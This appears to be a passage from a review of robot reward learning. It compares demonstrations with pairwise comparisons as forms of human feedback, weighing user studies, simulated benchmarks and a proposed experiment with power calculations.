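In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) had people teach a Franka arm in three ways. In kinesthetic teaching, people moved the arm by hand. With a virtual-reality (VR) controller, the gripper copied their hand movements. With a spacemouse, which works much like a joystick, they set the gripper's speed and direction. The tasks were opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing the pump of a sanitizer bottle.

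Twelve computer science or engineering students took part, half of them experts in training robots. They practised each kind of control on a separate task until they felt confident. They needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching than with the two teleoperation methods (p = 0.038). They found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating, and thought they performed better with it (p well below 0.01 for each), but it was the most physically demanding (p = 0.016).

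Most participants preferred moving the arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching) when they had a specific task to complete, but most would choose teleoperation for collecting a large set of demonstrations. Kinesthetic teaching takes physical effort, and it also takes extra time because the robot has to replay each run before the software can record the commands that produce it. Which controls are easiest may therefore depend on how many demonstrations a person has to give.

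Li and colleagues also trained robots on the demonstrations, using a method that copies actions without inferring a reward. One person provided all the training data, giving 100 demonstrations per task with each kind of control after practising equally with each. Robots trained on kinesthetic data succeeded more often than the others with the drawer, by a large margin, and with the glass. With the sanitizer pump, they did worse than robots trained on teleoperation data.

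The trouble with the pump arose because the software recorded the gripper's position but not how hard the person was pushing. The robot's controller behaves like a spring that pulls the gripper towards a target. To use illustrative figures, if it pulls with 10 newtons for every centimetre of distance and the pump resists with 20 newtons, a robot aiming for the recorded position will stop 2 centimetres short. When a replay failed, the researchers ran it again with a correction, so the robot pressed the pump but the recorded actions became jerky.

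A reward learner would have to give such demonstrations a low β_D even if the person had pressed the pump perfectly. A questionnaire would not reveal the problem. Participants rated kinesthetic teaching about as favourably on the pump task as on the others, even though the replay took twice as long.

The three controls also produced different kinds of data. In the two tasks without strong contact, people who moved the arm by hand tended to make similar movements from similar positions, while teleoperated runs covered a wider range of positions. Li and colleagues mixed a small number of kinesthetic demonstrations with VR ones and report success rates 20% higher on average than with one kind alone. The advantage over a full set of kinesthetic data was smaller. With the glass, the robot succeeded 75% of the time after 100 mixed demonstrations and 70% after 100 kinesthetic ones, a difference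 of one success in 20 attempts.

That variety may be less useful to a reward learner. A robot that copies actions can learn from how a person recovers after drifting off course, but a reward learner may infer that the person didn't mind drifting, unless it gives the run a low β_D.

### When moving the arm by hand is the hard way

Kinesthetic teaching, the easy option in that study, was the harder one for the 24 participants in *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (Maric, Zoric and colleagues, 2024). They had to connect dots on a whiteboard with straight lines, either by holding a "virtual marker", a pen whose position was tracked by cameras, or by guiding a Franka arm with a pen attached. Everyone used both methods, with a pen that left a trace and one that didn't, and the researchers varied the order.

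Drawing with the virtual marker was on average eight times faster than guiding the arm and involved about half the workload. The lines were also straighter and varied less from person to person. When people guided the arm, they pressed harder and less steadily, and the pen often lost contact with the board. Maric and colleagues report averages without significance tests, but chance is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference in time.

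Participants rated their own performance about the same with both methods, which surprised Maric and colleagues. They suspect that some people answered that item the wrong way round, because a low score means good performance on this questionnaire, while the highest grade is the best in local schools. The same mistake could distort any study that uses the questionnaire's overall score to compare demonstrations with comparisons.

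The virtual marker is easy to use partly because the person draws with her own arm, without the robot. The robot must then be able to follow the same path, but the study measured the quality of the drawings and did not have the robot reproduce them. This may not matter much on a flat whiteboard, but in a task that involves reaching around an obstacle, a person could demonstrate a movement that the robot's joints don't allow. This is the reverse of the problem Jonnavittula and Losey describe.

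The two studies are consistent because each compared kinesthetic teaching with a different method. Moving a heavy arm by hand is easier than steering it with a VR controller but harder than using a pen. We therefore can't infer much about people's β_D from the fact that they taught a robot arm. The Fetch participants might have found the same reaching task easy to demonstrate if they had traced the gripper's path with a tracked marker.

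### Is it skill or taste?

People also differ in how well they handle the same controls. Li and colleagues left the six non-experts out of their analysis of data quality because these participants' demonstrations were too noisy and too different from one another, but a robot in someone's home would have to learn from people like them.

A learner that assumes everyone is equally skilled will attribute differences in skill to differences in preference. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) estimate skill along with the reward. Their software assigns a probability to each combination of reward and skill level, and updates it with Bayes' rule after each demonstration. They express skill as a noise level, which is the inverse of β, so a noise level of 0.1 corresponds to a β of 10.

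In a small example, a woman steers a robot through a warehouse with marked roads. Either she likes the robot to keep to the roads, which makes choosing the road worth 1 unit at each junction, or she doesn't care. Her β_D is either 3 or 0.3, and the four combinations of preference and β_D are equally likely at first. At four junctions the road and the alternative are equally short, and she takes the road at two of them.

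A learner that assumes a β_D of 3 puts the chance that she likes roads at only 3%, because a skilled driver who liked them would rarely leave them. A learner that allows for both skill levels puts the chance at 33%, because a clumsy driver who likes roads could easily produce the same run.

Her other moves can help distinguish between the two explanations. At four more junctions, one of the two routes is a detour that is 1 unit worse whether or not she likes roads.

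| Detours she takes at the four extra junctions | Belief that her β_D is 3 | Belief that she likes roads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Two | 0.02 | 0.48 |

If she avoids every detour, she is probably a good driver who left the roads because she doesn't care about them. If she takes two detours, she is probably a poor driver, and her run gives almost no evidence about roads. The learner with a fixed β_D of 3 would stay at 3% in both cases, because drivers would want to avoid the detours whether or not they care about roads.

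Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested their method on simulated drivers and random maps. Learners that assumed the wrong skill level made more errors about preferences, and vice versa. However, the test favored the new method, because the researchers deliberately gave the other learners a wrong assumption every time, while the new method always had the correct combination among its candidates. Its accuracy fell when they removed that combination. It also had trouble telling two low skill levels apart after 20 runs, though more runs helped.

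They then applied the method to data from six real people in an earlier study. Each person had marked roads and restricted areas on the floor plan of a simulated warehouse and had then steered a robot through it once. The method estimated a noise level of about 0.3 for three of them and between 0.87 and 1 for the other three.

Two of the less skilled drivers took the longest routes, at 168 and 176 steps, yet the method inferred that they cared most about keeping the route short. The inference is plausible if they steered badly, but nobody can check it because their true preferences are unknown. One reason to doubt it is that the method gave both drivers a weight of zero on avoiding restricted areas, even though they had marked those areas themselves and one of them never entered any.

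The other driver with a high noise level took 132 steps, close to the lowest number in the group, and stayed out of the restricted areas. The method couldn't determine whether this person was a skilled driver who didn't care about roads or a poor driver who didn't care about restricted areas.

A comparison might have settled the matter. The software could show this person one run that keeps to the roads but cuts through a restricted area, and another that avoids the area but leaves the roads. Someone who cares about restricted areas but not roads would choose the second run, someone with the opposite preferences would choose the first, and neither would need to steer. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used only demonstrations, so they didn't test this, but the example suggests that a few comparisons could help a learner interpret demonstrations as well as give it more information.

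A person's skill can also change while she is teaching. If the software estimates β_D from her first few runs, the estimate may soon be too low. The software would then give too little weight to her later demonstrations and might ask for comparisons it no longer needed.

### Some comparisons waste the answer

Comparisons require no steering, but they can still be hard. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot learning how fast to move when picking up plates. The preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, and the robot asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the person can't see the difference between the two options.

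Volume removal, the method that Palan and colleagues used to choose comparisons for the Fetch arm, can lead to questions like this. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues analyse, a pair gets the highest score when the software considers both answers equally likely. The score is the same whether the answer is uncertain because people want different things or because everyone would be guessing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical runs always get the best possible score, even though the answer provides no information.

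They recommend choosing pairs by information gain instead, which they write as a difference:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about which run the person will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if her weights were known, which is high when she finds the two runs about equally good. A good pair has a high first term and a low second term.

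The plate example shows the difference between the two scores. Each person has a favourite speed, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and loses 1 unit of reward for every metre per second above or below it. With a β_C of 1, the scores are:

| Speeds compared (m/s) | Volume-removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 2.5 and 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

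All three pairs get the top score for volume removal, but the last one provides about 100 times as much information as the middle one. A person who answered a hundred comparisons like 4.9 against 5.1 might seem to have a very low β_C, even though the problem was the software's choice of questions.

In the user study, 15 people compared behaviors of a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 did the same for a real Fetch arm. For each task, they answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, in random order, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart among these questions, a difference that was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005) but not for the Fetch arm.

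The robots also seem to have learned more from the easier questions. Participants watched one run based on each learned reward. For both the car and the tossing robot, they significantly preferred the run based on the reward learned from information-gain questions (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues left the Fetch arm out of this test because computing its best run would have taken too long.

These results don't necessarily mean that DemPref asked its Fetch participants bad questions. The proof about identical runs assumes that the two answers' probabilities add up to 1, but in DemPref's simplified formula, two identical runs each have a probability of 1, so neither answer removes anything and the pair scores zero. DemPref therefore avoided the worst questions, though some of its pairs may still have been hard to judge.

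Information gain depends on the model of how people choose, and a large difference in reward isn't always easy to see. Two runs may differ in speed, height and distance from an obstacle, so the person has to weigh these differences against each other. Bıyık and colleagues suggest favouring pairs that differ mainly in one feature. They also tried an "About Equal" option, which reduced the number of wrong answers from simulated users.

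### Does a better view help?

Even a well-chosen pair can be hard to judge if the person can't see it properly. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to compare runs in which a wheeled robot drove past a person standing in a room with obstacles. Participants saw the runs in VR, in a video from above, and in a video from the standing person's point of view. They answered the same 25 comparisons in each format, for a total of 2,325 answers. Both the formats and the comparisons were in random order.

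Participants were more confident in their answers in VR than with either kind of video. They also found it easier to express their preferences in VR than with the video from the person's point of view, and had a clearer sense of the space. About 81% ranked VR as the most useful format, and 91% ranked it as the one they would most want to use. The formats did not differ significantly in their rankings for ease of use, perhaps because clicking on A or B is simple in any of them.

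People can be confident in inaccurate answers, and VR was also more fun, which may have influenced the ratings. De Heuvel and colleagues also report that the consistency of people's preferences differed between formats, which is more important for reward learning. A robot that passes close by may look fine from above but feel threatening in VR. In that case, a change of answer would reflect a different experience of the same run, and averaging over the formats would not remove the disagreement.

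Comparisons can also be tiring because people have to answer so many. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people compare groups of runs at once. Their interface arranges short clips in a circular chart, with similar clips close together. The person selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and chooses the better group. The software then turns this answer into several pairwise preferences, one for each clip in the larger group.

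Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one to teach a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. They had 21 minutes with each, and the researchers balanced the order. The mean reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim this difference is statistically significant. The group interface produced the better robot for seven of the ten people, and an exact test on that split gives a p-value of 0.34.

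People produced 86.7% more preferences with the group interface in the same time. The gain in information may have been smaller, because several preferences came from a single judgement. If someone ranks a group of five clips above a group of three by mistake, the software may record up to five wrong preferences.

The error rate was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs. However, people could choose some of the groups themselves and may have chosen ones that were easy to tell apart, so the lower error rate doesn't show that they judged more carefully.

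In simulations, the interactive group method achieved 69.34% higher rewards than pairwise comparisons. When both methods used the same number of preferences, the advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.078). Much of the benefit may therefore come from collecting more preferences from each answer.

Participants rated the pairwise interface easier to use than the group interface, and the person who trained the best robot found comparing groups more mentally demanding. Harder questions can evidently be worthwhile if they provide enough extra information.

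### Measuring both kinds of difficulty

Whether demonstrations or comparisons work better should depend on how hard it is for a particular person to demonstrate with the given controls, relative to how hard it is for them to answer the given comparison questions. A study that measures only one of these difficulties cannot explain why one type of feedback worked better.

A study can calibrate on a reward that participants know, as Ghosal and colleagues did, and estimate β_D and β_C for each person. The comparisons should include small differences in reward as well as large ones, since β_C has no finite estimate if someone gets every answer right. A person with a β_C of 2 would choose the better run 73% of the time when the difference in reward is 0.5, 88% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 2. If someone's answers don't follow the predicted curve, a single β_C doesn't describe their comparisons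 well.

For demonstrations, the starting positions should require some steering, such as a turn around an area that loses points. The software also needs to accurately record what the person did. Otherwise, a problem like the one with the sanitizer pump would look like a lack of skill.

Time matters because β measures only how reliable each piece of feedback is. In the forty-option model, a demonstration gives 0.52 bits at a β of 3 and a comparison gives 0.49. If a demonstration takes a minute, including the time to reset the robot, and a comparison takes 20 seconds, comparisons initially provide nearly three times as much information per minute. Adding the 45-second delay from the Fetch study to each comparison would make them provide slightly less than demonstrations. Researchers should therefore report practice, waiting, replays and resets separately, because faster software could remove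 only some of them.

Bıyık and colleagues describe a way for software to account for the burden of answering when it chooses questions. It subtracts a penalty from each comparison's information gain and stops asking when no comparison's gain exceeds its penalty. The same rule could cover demonstrations, but someone would have to decide how many bits to subtract for each minute of a person's time.

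Repeating some of the items would show how consistent people are without anyone knowing their true reward. If a person gives the same answer to a repeated comparison 82% of the time, and her errors are independent, she chooses the run she prefers 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). The repeats should use the same interface, because a change of view can change the preference, and be far enough apart that she doesn't remember her earlier answer. Inconsistent answers may mean that the two runs are about equally good, and consistent ones can share a bias.

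Repeated demonstrations from the same starting position are harder to interpret. Someone's runs may vary in height because she can't hold the arm steady or because she doesn't care about height. Having her repeat a demonstration under a known reward would help, since the researchers would know which variations lowered her score.

Workload ratings would add information about effort if the same people tried both types of feedback in a balanced order. Mental and physical demand need separate scores because the clearest difference between Merker and colleagues' two groups was physical. But ratings can't replace a measure of learning. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, people taught a robot to play cup-and-ball either by comparing two attempts or by giving each attempt a star rating. The robot learned faster from comparisons, which a follow-up study attributed to how well people gave the feedback,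 but people's ratings of the experience did not differ significantly between the two methods.

Researchers could combine these measures in an experiment that varies both kinds of difficulty. The same people would demonstrate with a normal controller and with one that responds half a second late, which makes steering harder without changing the arm or the task. They would also answer two sets of comparisons, one with clearly different runs and one with runs that are hard to tell apart. A single learning method would use each type of feedback separately, and each type would take the same amount of the person's time.

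If relative difficulty determines which method works better, demonstrations should do best with the normal controller against the hard comparisons, and worst with the delayed controller against the easy ones. If comparisons won in all four combinations, relative difficulty could not fully explain the result. Another factor might be that comparisons can show people runs that nobody would demonstrate.

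## Can these studies show that one feedback type is generally better?

These studies can't yet show that one feedback type is generally better. Either demonstrations or comparisons can do better on average across several domains, depending on which domains the researchers include, even if every individual result is correct. The studies also differ in how much feedback each method received, which algorithm learned from it and how reliable people were assumed to be, and any of these differences can change which method does better.

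### What do researchers claim?

Merker and colleagues call comparisons a "low-effort channel", and Palan and colleagues describe them as more accurate than demonstrations. These claims are most convincing when a person, like the joystick user in the coffee example, can recognize a good run but can't produce one.

An easy comparison can still produce an inaccurate answer. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls either-or preferences "ambiguous and noisy" in practice. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared pairs of animated clips, with each clip's total reward shown on screen to help with close comparisons. For some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect.

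These answers were mistakes only if the machine is supposed to learn the researchers' reward. If it should move in a way that people like, the volunteers were right and the reward was incomplete. Even then, a study that scores people against an assigned reward would count all such answers as errors.

The usual argument for demonstrations is that each one is more informative than a comparison. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes that a choice between two runs can convey only limited information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes the best case for demonstrations, in which β goes to infinity and a single demonstration implies that the person prefers that run to every alternative. On Ghosal and colleagues' board, 25 moves with four options each allow about 10¹⁵ sequences, so one perfect run would imply an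 enormous number of comparisons.

Most of those comparisons would be redundant, however. In the forty-option model with two directions, a perfect demonstration shows that one path is better than the 39 others, but it provides only 2 bits of information. Two well-chosen comparisons, answered without error, would provide the same amount. The software could first ask the user to compare the lowest path with the one furthest from the box, which would narrow the four candidate rewards to two, and then ask a second question to decide between those.

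The two sets of claims are compatible because they concern effort, accuracy and information per item, which are different from each other and from regret. A demonstration can be tiring and full of errors and still be more informative than a comparison.

### Choosing the domains can choose the winner

Suppose researchers measure the regret of both methods in domains with easy controls and in domains with hard ones. These figures are invented:

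| Domains | Regret from demonstrations | Regret from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Easy controls | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Hard controls | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Average of one easy and one hard | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Average of three easy and one hard | 0.1625 | 0.20 |

A paper with one easy domain and one hard one would report that comparisons work better on average, while a paper with three easy domains and one hard one would report that demonstrations do. Both sets of measurements would be correct, and testing more people in the same domains wouldn't resolve the disagreement. With these figures, demonstrations have the lower average regret whenever more than 60% of the domains are easy.

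Counting wins instead of averaging regret can give yet another answer. If 11 of 20 domains are easy, demonstrations win in most domains but have a higher average regret than comparisons (0.21 against 0.20) because they do so badly in the other nine.

Choosing domains at random would remove deliberate bias, but a small sample could still be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose half of all domains are easy to demonstrate in, so comparisons have the lower average regret. A study of four randomly chosen domains would still include at least three easy ones 31% of the time, and would then favour demonstrations.

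To say that one method is "generally" better, researchers would have to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each one. They could weight tasks by how often people will teach them, but nobody seems to have those figures. The weights matter if even one domain clearly favors the method that loses elsewhere.

Koppol and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in people's preferences. Besides the 72 people who gave feedback on a lunar lander, another 72 gave feedback on photo captions. The caption group demonstrated by typing a word of their own and compared by choosing the better of two words. The lander group had ranked demonstrating ahead of comparing, but the caption group ranked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down first, comparing second and demonstrating third.

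The caption group were nevertheless more confident in the captions they typed than in their comparisons (p < 0.01), so which feedback type did better depended on the measure as well as the domain. Koppol and colleagues compared the two rankings without a significance test. The reversal also concerns people's preferences, so it may not extend to regret.

### Is one demonstration worth 64 comparisons?

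Any test of the two methods needs a limit on feedback, and researchers set it in several ways. Mehta and Losey gave each system six pieces of feedback. Kompatscher and colleagues gave people the same 21 minutes with each interface. Palan and colleagues chose amounts of feedback from which a simulated agent learned about equally well.

A study that collects equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons tends to favour demonstrations, because each one contains many choices, while a study that allows equal time for each favours whichever interface is faster. Suppose a demonstration takes 60 seconds, including the reset, and a comparison takes 15. Collecting 64 of each would take 64 minutes for demonstrations and 16 for comparisons, so a study with equal numbers would give demonstrators four times as long.

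*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback using only simulated people. Its software trains one neural network to estimate the reward from any mixture of demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and "stops", where a supervisor interrupts a run that is going badly. Each kind has its own formula for the probability of the feedback under a given reward, much like the two formulas for demonstrations and comparisons.

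In Baur and colleagues' three gridworlds, the software learned from either one demonstration or 64 comparisons. On two classic control tasks, swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot) and balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), it learned from four demonstrations or 256 comparisons. On a lunar lander, it learned from 32 demonstrations or 256 comparisons. They also ran a version with equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, 256 of each for the lander and 64 of each for every other task.

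They scored the resulting behaviour under the true reward. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward, so scores can exceed 100.

| Task | Original budget: demonstrations | Original budget: comparisons | Equal budget: demonstrations | Equal budget: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 80.4 | 59.2 | 45.4 | 59.0 |
| Sparse grid | 95.0 | 80.0 | 60.7 | 70.0 |
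| Trap grid | 46.5 | 78.3 | 45.0 | 74.5 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 74.4 | 99.6 | 98.3 |
| CartPole | 97.4 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar lander | 115.7 | 47.5 | 115.7 | 47.5 |

Demonstrations did better on five of the six tasks with the original budgets, even though there were far fewer of them. When the budgets were equal, comparisons did better on all three grids, but only the gap on the trap grid is clear. On the other two, the gap is no larger than the standard error of the difference, so chance could easily explain it.

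The equal-budget results also depend heavily on the choice of domains. Demonstrations lead by 77.7 to 74.9 over all six tasks, but comparisons lead by 80.4 to 70.1 when the lunar lander is excluded.

The budget doesn't seem to explain why the results changed. On the grids, comparisons used 64 items in both versions. The equal-budget version should have used more than the single original demonstration, yet demonstrations scored much lower on two of the grids. On Acrobot, 64 comparisons scored 98.3, while 256 had scored 74.4. Baur and colleagues tuned the software separately for each version and searched over more settings in the equal-budget one, so the tuning may have mattered more than the feedback.

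The supposedly equal budgets may also have differed. Baur and colleagues capped the number of demonstrations, for example at 16 in the grids and 32 in the control tasks, because additional ones soon stop helping. Their software reassigns the excess to other kinds of feedback, but a learner that uses only demonstrations has no other kind, so it may have had 16 demonstrations against 64 comparisons. The lander's demonstration scores fit this explanation, since a cap of 32 would not have changed its original number of demonstrations. With the made-up times above, 16 demonstrations and 64 comparisons would each take 16 minutes, so the cap could have made the test fairer.

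The quality of the feedback favoured demonstrations. The simulated demonstrators were close to expert, with a β of 10 in the grids. The grid comparisons were between random ten-step stretches from an agent that moved at random, and the software did not try to pick informative pairs. This is roughly like a user study in which demonstrating is easy and the comparison questions are poor.

Learning from both kinds of feedback together, with the original budgets, was never much better than learning from the better of the two alone. It scored 80.1, 90.0 and 77.1 on the grids. But its lowest score on any of the six tasks was 75.6, while demonstrations alone fell to 46.5 and comparisons alone to 47.5, so a designer who doesn't know which kind will fail may prefer a mixture. As in the Fetch study, a mixture's success is not evidence of how well comparisons work alone.

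### What does the learner assume about people?

A wrong β can change the results even when the tasks and budgets are the same. In another test, Baur and colleagues generated demonstrations with a β of 0.1 but left the learner's β at 10, which treats demonstrators as near-expert. For comparisons, they set the learner's β to 5 when the true value was 0.01.

On the cliff grid, learning from demonstrations fell from 80.4 to 15.0, while learning from comparisons fell from 59.2 to 46.9. On the sparse grid, demonstrations fell from 95.0 to 9.9 and comparisons from 80.0 to 20.0. Comparisons therefore moved ahead of demonstrations on both grids. The results varied so much between runs that this new lead could be due to chance, but the fall for demonstrations is far too large to be explained that way.

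The learner that used all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its score on these two grids when only the comparisons were this noisy. When only the demonstrations were noisy, it kept 38% on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse one.

The score of 46.9 at a β of 0.01 is puzzlingly high, given that random behaviour scores 0. At that β, a simulated person who sees a difference of 1 unit of reward per step picks the better run only 50.25% of the time. Unless rewards in these grids are very large, the choices were almost random, so some of the score must have come from luck or from the way the learner works. Small differences between kinds of feedback are therefore hard to interpret in these grids.

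Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, also used simulated people but reached different conclusions about noise. They compared six kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, corrections, scores for groups of similar moments ("descriptions") and comparisons between such groups. Their ten environments included simulated walking robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks.

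They found that other kinds of feedback could match or surpass comparisons, which they saw as challenging the assumption that comparisons are superior. Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally did best, but demonstrations did best in Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot.

Each dataset contained 10,000 items, which would take a person about 28 hours to provide at ten seconds each. With so much data, it hardly matters whether a demonstration is more informative than a comparison, which is the main argument for demonstrations. The results are therefore a poor guide for someone who has to teach a robot with six demonstrations or twenty comparisons.

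The learning algorithm also limited what demonstrations could teach. Metz and colleagues turned each demonstration into a comparison in which the expert's run is preferred to random behaviour. Suppose an expert passes a cyclist at 2 metres, while the random car swerves across the road. The learner can infer that passing at 2 metres is better than swerving, but learns little about whether the expert would have accepted 1 metre. The Boltzmann formula for demonstrations would also compare the expert's run with the 1-metre run. Metz and colleagues report that comparing demonstrations with random behaviour worked better than comparing them with other imperfect runs, so their choice was reasonable for their learner, but another algorithm might have learned more from the same demonstrations.

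Their comparisons were also easier than real ones might be. The software left out any pair whose rewards differed by less than 10% of the standard deviation, and in the main tests it answered all the others correctly. Real people would have to judge some closely matched pairs, or at least spend time deciding to skip them.

Metz and colleagues found that adding noise changed the rewards learned from demonstrations less than those learned from comparisons, while Baur and colleagues found demonstrations to be the weak point. These findings seem to conflict, but the two groups used different kinds of noise. Baur and colleagues' noisy demonstrators chose bad moves, which the learner treated as expert choices. Metz and colleagues added random errors to the recorded states and actions of expert runs. Such errors don't reproduce what happens when someone oversteers, ends up in a different place and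 has to recover.

The rewards learned from demonstrations also matched the true reward less closely than most others did, even without noise. However, agents trained on poorly matching rewards sometimes behaved well. In Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, they came close to expert performance, most noticeably with demonstrations.

### Does anyone need a general winner?

An engineer building a product for one domain doesn't need to weight domains. If her customers will steer a robot arm from a keyboard, and the invented figures for hard controls apply, she should use comparisons, regardless of the results for steering wheels. But she needs results from studies with similar customers, controls and questions. Matching on "robot arm" alone isn't specific enough, because Li and colleagues' participants found the same arm much easier to move by hand than to teleoperate.

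Software could also choose the kind of feedback as it goes, which would avoid having to pick one kind in advance. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that chooses among demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes-or-no judgements of a single run. It finds the question with the highest information gain for each kind, then asks the best one overall. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the reward and repeats the search.

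The method can account for the person's effort by dividing the information gain by the logarithm of an effort score. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the scores at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgement. The logarithm considerably weakens the effect of these scores. A demonstration needs only 30% more information than a comparison to be chosen over it, because ln 20 / ln 10 is 1.30. Without the logarithm, it would need twice as much.

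In simulations that treated every kind of question as equal effort for the user, the method usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, though in the lunar lander task it sometimes went back to demonstrations. When the simulations accounted for differences in effort, it asked for more yes-or-no judgements. On average over the simulated tasks, it learned better than DemPref and better than methods that used only one kind of feedback. Its advantage was most consistent when every question started from the same situation, where a second demonstration is often nearly identical to the first and so adds little information.

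These simulations used a perfect teacher, and the learner assumed a β of 20 for every kind of feedback. If the person has a bad joystick, a β that high could make the learner request the wrong kind of feedback, as in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations. In the forty-option model, the learner would request a demonstration even after allowing for the costs. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that future work set β separately for each kind of feedback.

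People may also decline to give some kinds of feedback. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method that accounts for the probability of a reply, the information gained and the effort required. It first selects the situations where feedback matters most, then picks a format. For example, suppose a demonstration would provide 1.39 bits and a comparison 0.50 bits, but the person agrees to demonstrate only 30% of the time and answers comparisons 95% of the time. Multiplying each gain by the chance of a reply gives 0.42 bits for the demonstration and 0.48 for the comparison, so the comparison is the better request.

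Anand and Saisubramanian also tested their method in simulation. Adaptive methods may well be more useful than a general ranking, but they need estimates of how reliable people are, how much effort each kind of feedback takes and how often people reply, and only studies with people can supply those estimates.

### A test that could separate the causes

To find out whether awkward controls change the winner, researchers could simplify the proposed experiment with normal and delayed controllers by using only one set of comparisons. They would still need a single learning method and equal time for each type of feedback. Each participant would teach under four conditions:

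| | Normal controller | Controller with a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Practise steering, then demonstrate | Practise steering, then demonstrate |
| Comparisons | Practise steering, then answer comparisons | Practise steering, then answer comparisons |

People don't use the controller to answer comparisons, so the delay shouldn't affect their answers. If people answer worse after practising with the delayed controller, it has probably tired or annoyed them, which may also have affected their demonstrations. Without this check, researchers might attribute the entire drop in demonstration quality to poor steering.

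The researchers would need to assign four rewards of similar difficulty and should rotate them between conditions so that no condition always has the easiest one. They should also spend equal time calibrating β_D and β_C.

Giving every condition equal time could make the sessions long. Kompatscher and colleagues tested two interfaces for 21 minutes each, in seven three-minute rounds, and the whole study took about two hours. Four conditions of that length would take 84 minutes, not counting practice or calibration, so researchers might need shorter conditions or two visits.

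Studies also need to balance the order of the conditions. Koppol and colleagues had three people per domain for each of the 24 possible orders. A smaller study could use four orders, chosen so that each condition appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once.

The main result would be the interaction, which is the change in the gap between the two methods when the controls get worse. If D and C are a person's regrets from demonstrations and comparisons, then

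interaction = (D_delayed − C_delayed) − (D_normal − C_normal)

With the invented figures, the interaction is (0.35 − 0.20) − (0.10 − 0.20), or 0.25. It would be 0 if the delay made no difference or harmed both methods equally.

Researchers should preregister this test, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting data. Otherwise they could calculate regret, cosine similarity, workload and two kinds of user rating, and emphasize whichever gave a significant result. If there is no real effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five independent measures has a p-value below 0.05.

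Every participant provides one interaction score, so a one-sample t-test can check whether the average differs from 0. Suppose the true average is half a standard deviation of those scores. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, the approximate number of people is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 31

The exact calculation for a t-test raises this to 34. Recruiting 36 would put nine people in each of the four orders. If each person used only one of the two controllers, detecting an effect of the same size would take about 64 people per controller, or 128 in total.

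Ghosal and colleagues had seven participants, Merker and colleagues 12 in each study, and Palan and colleagues 15. None of them tested this interaction, but the same calculation shows what a study of each size could detect.

| Participants | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations | Smallest observed effect with p < 0.05 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20% | 0.92 |
| 12 | 35% | 0.64 |
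| 15 | 44% | 0.55 |
| 34 | 81% | 0.35 |

A study of seven people would miss this effect four times out of five. Any significant result in the right direction would overestimate the effect by at least 85%, because a smaller estimate would not reach significance. A literature of small studies can therefore make awkward controls seem to have either no effect or a very large one.

Small samples are enough if the effect is large and the measurements are precise. Suppose the delay affects everyone equally and each of a person's four regret scores has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.25. The interaction score then has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the invented effect of 0.25 is half a standard deviation and takes 34 people to detect. If the error's standard deviation were only 0.1, the same effect would be 1.25 standard deviations, and eight people would be enough. Collecting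 more feedback from each person could therefore partly replace recruiting more people, unless participants get tired.

A significant interaction would show that the controller affects the gap between the two feedback types, but not that it changes which one does better. If regret from demonstrations rose from 0.25 with the normal controller to 0.40 with the delayed one, while regret from comparisons stayed at 0.20, the interaction would be 0.15 and comparisons would do better with both controllers. To show a reversal, the researchers would also have to find that demonstrations did better with the normal controller and comparisons did better with the delayed one. They should preregister both tests and choose a sample size large enough to detect the smaller of the two gaps.
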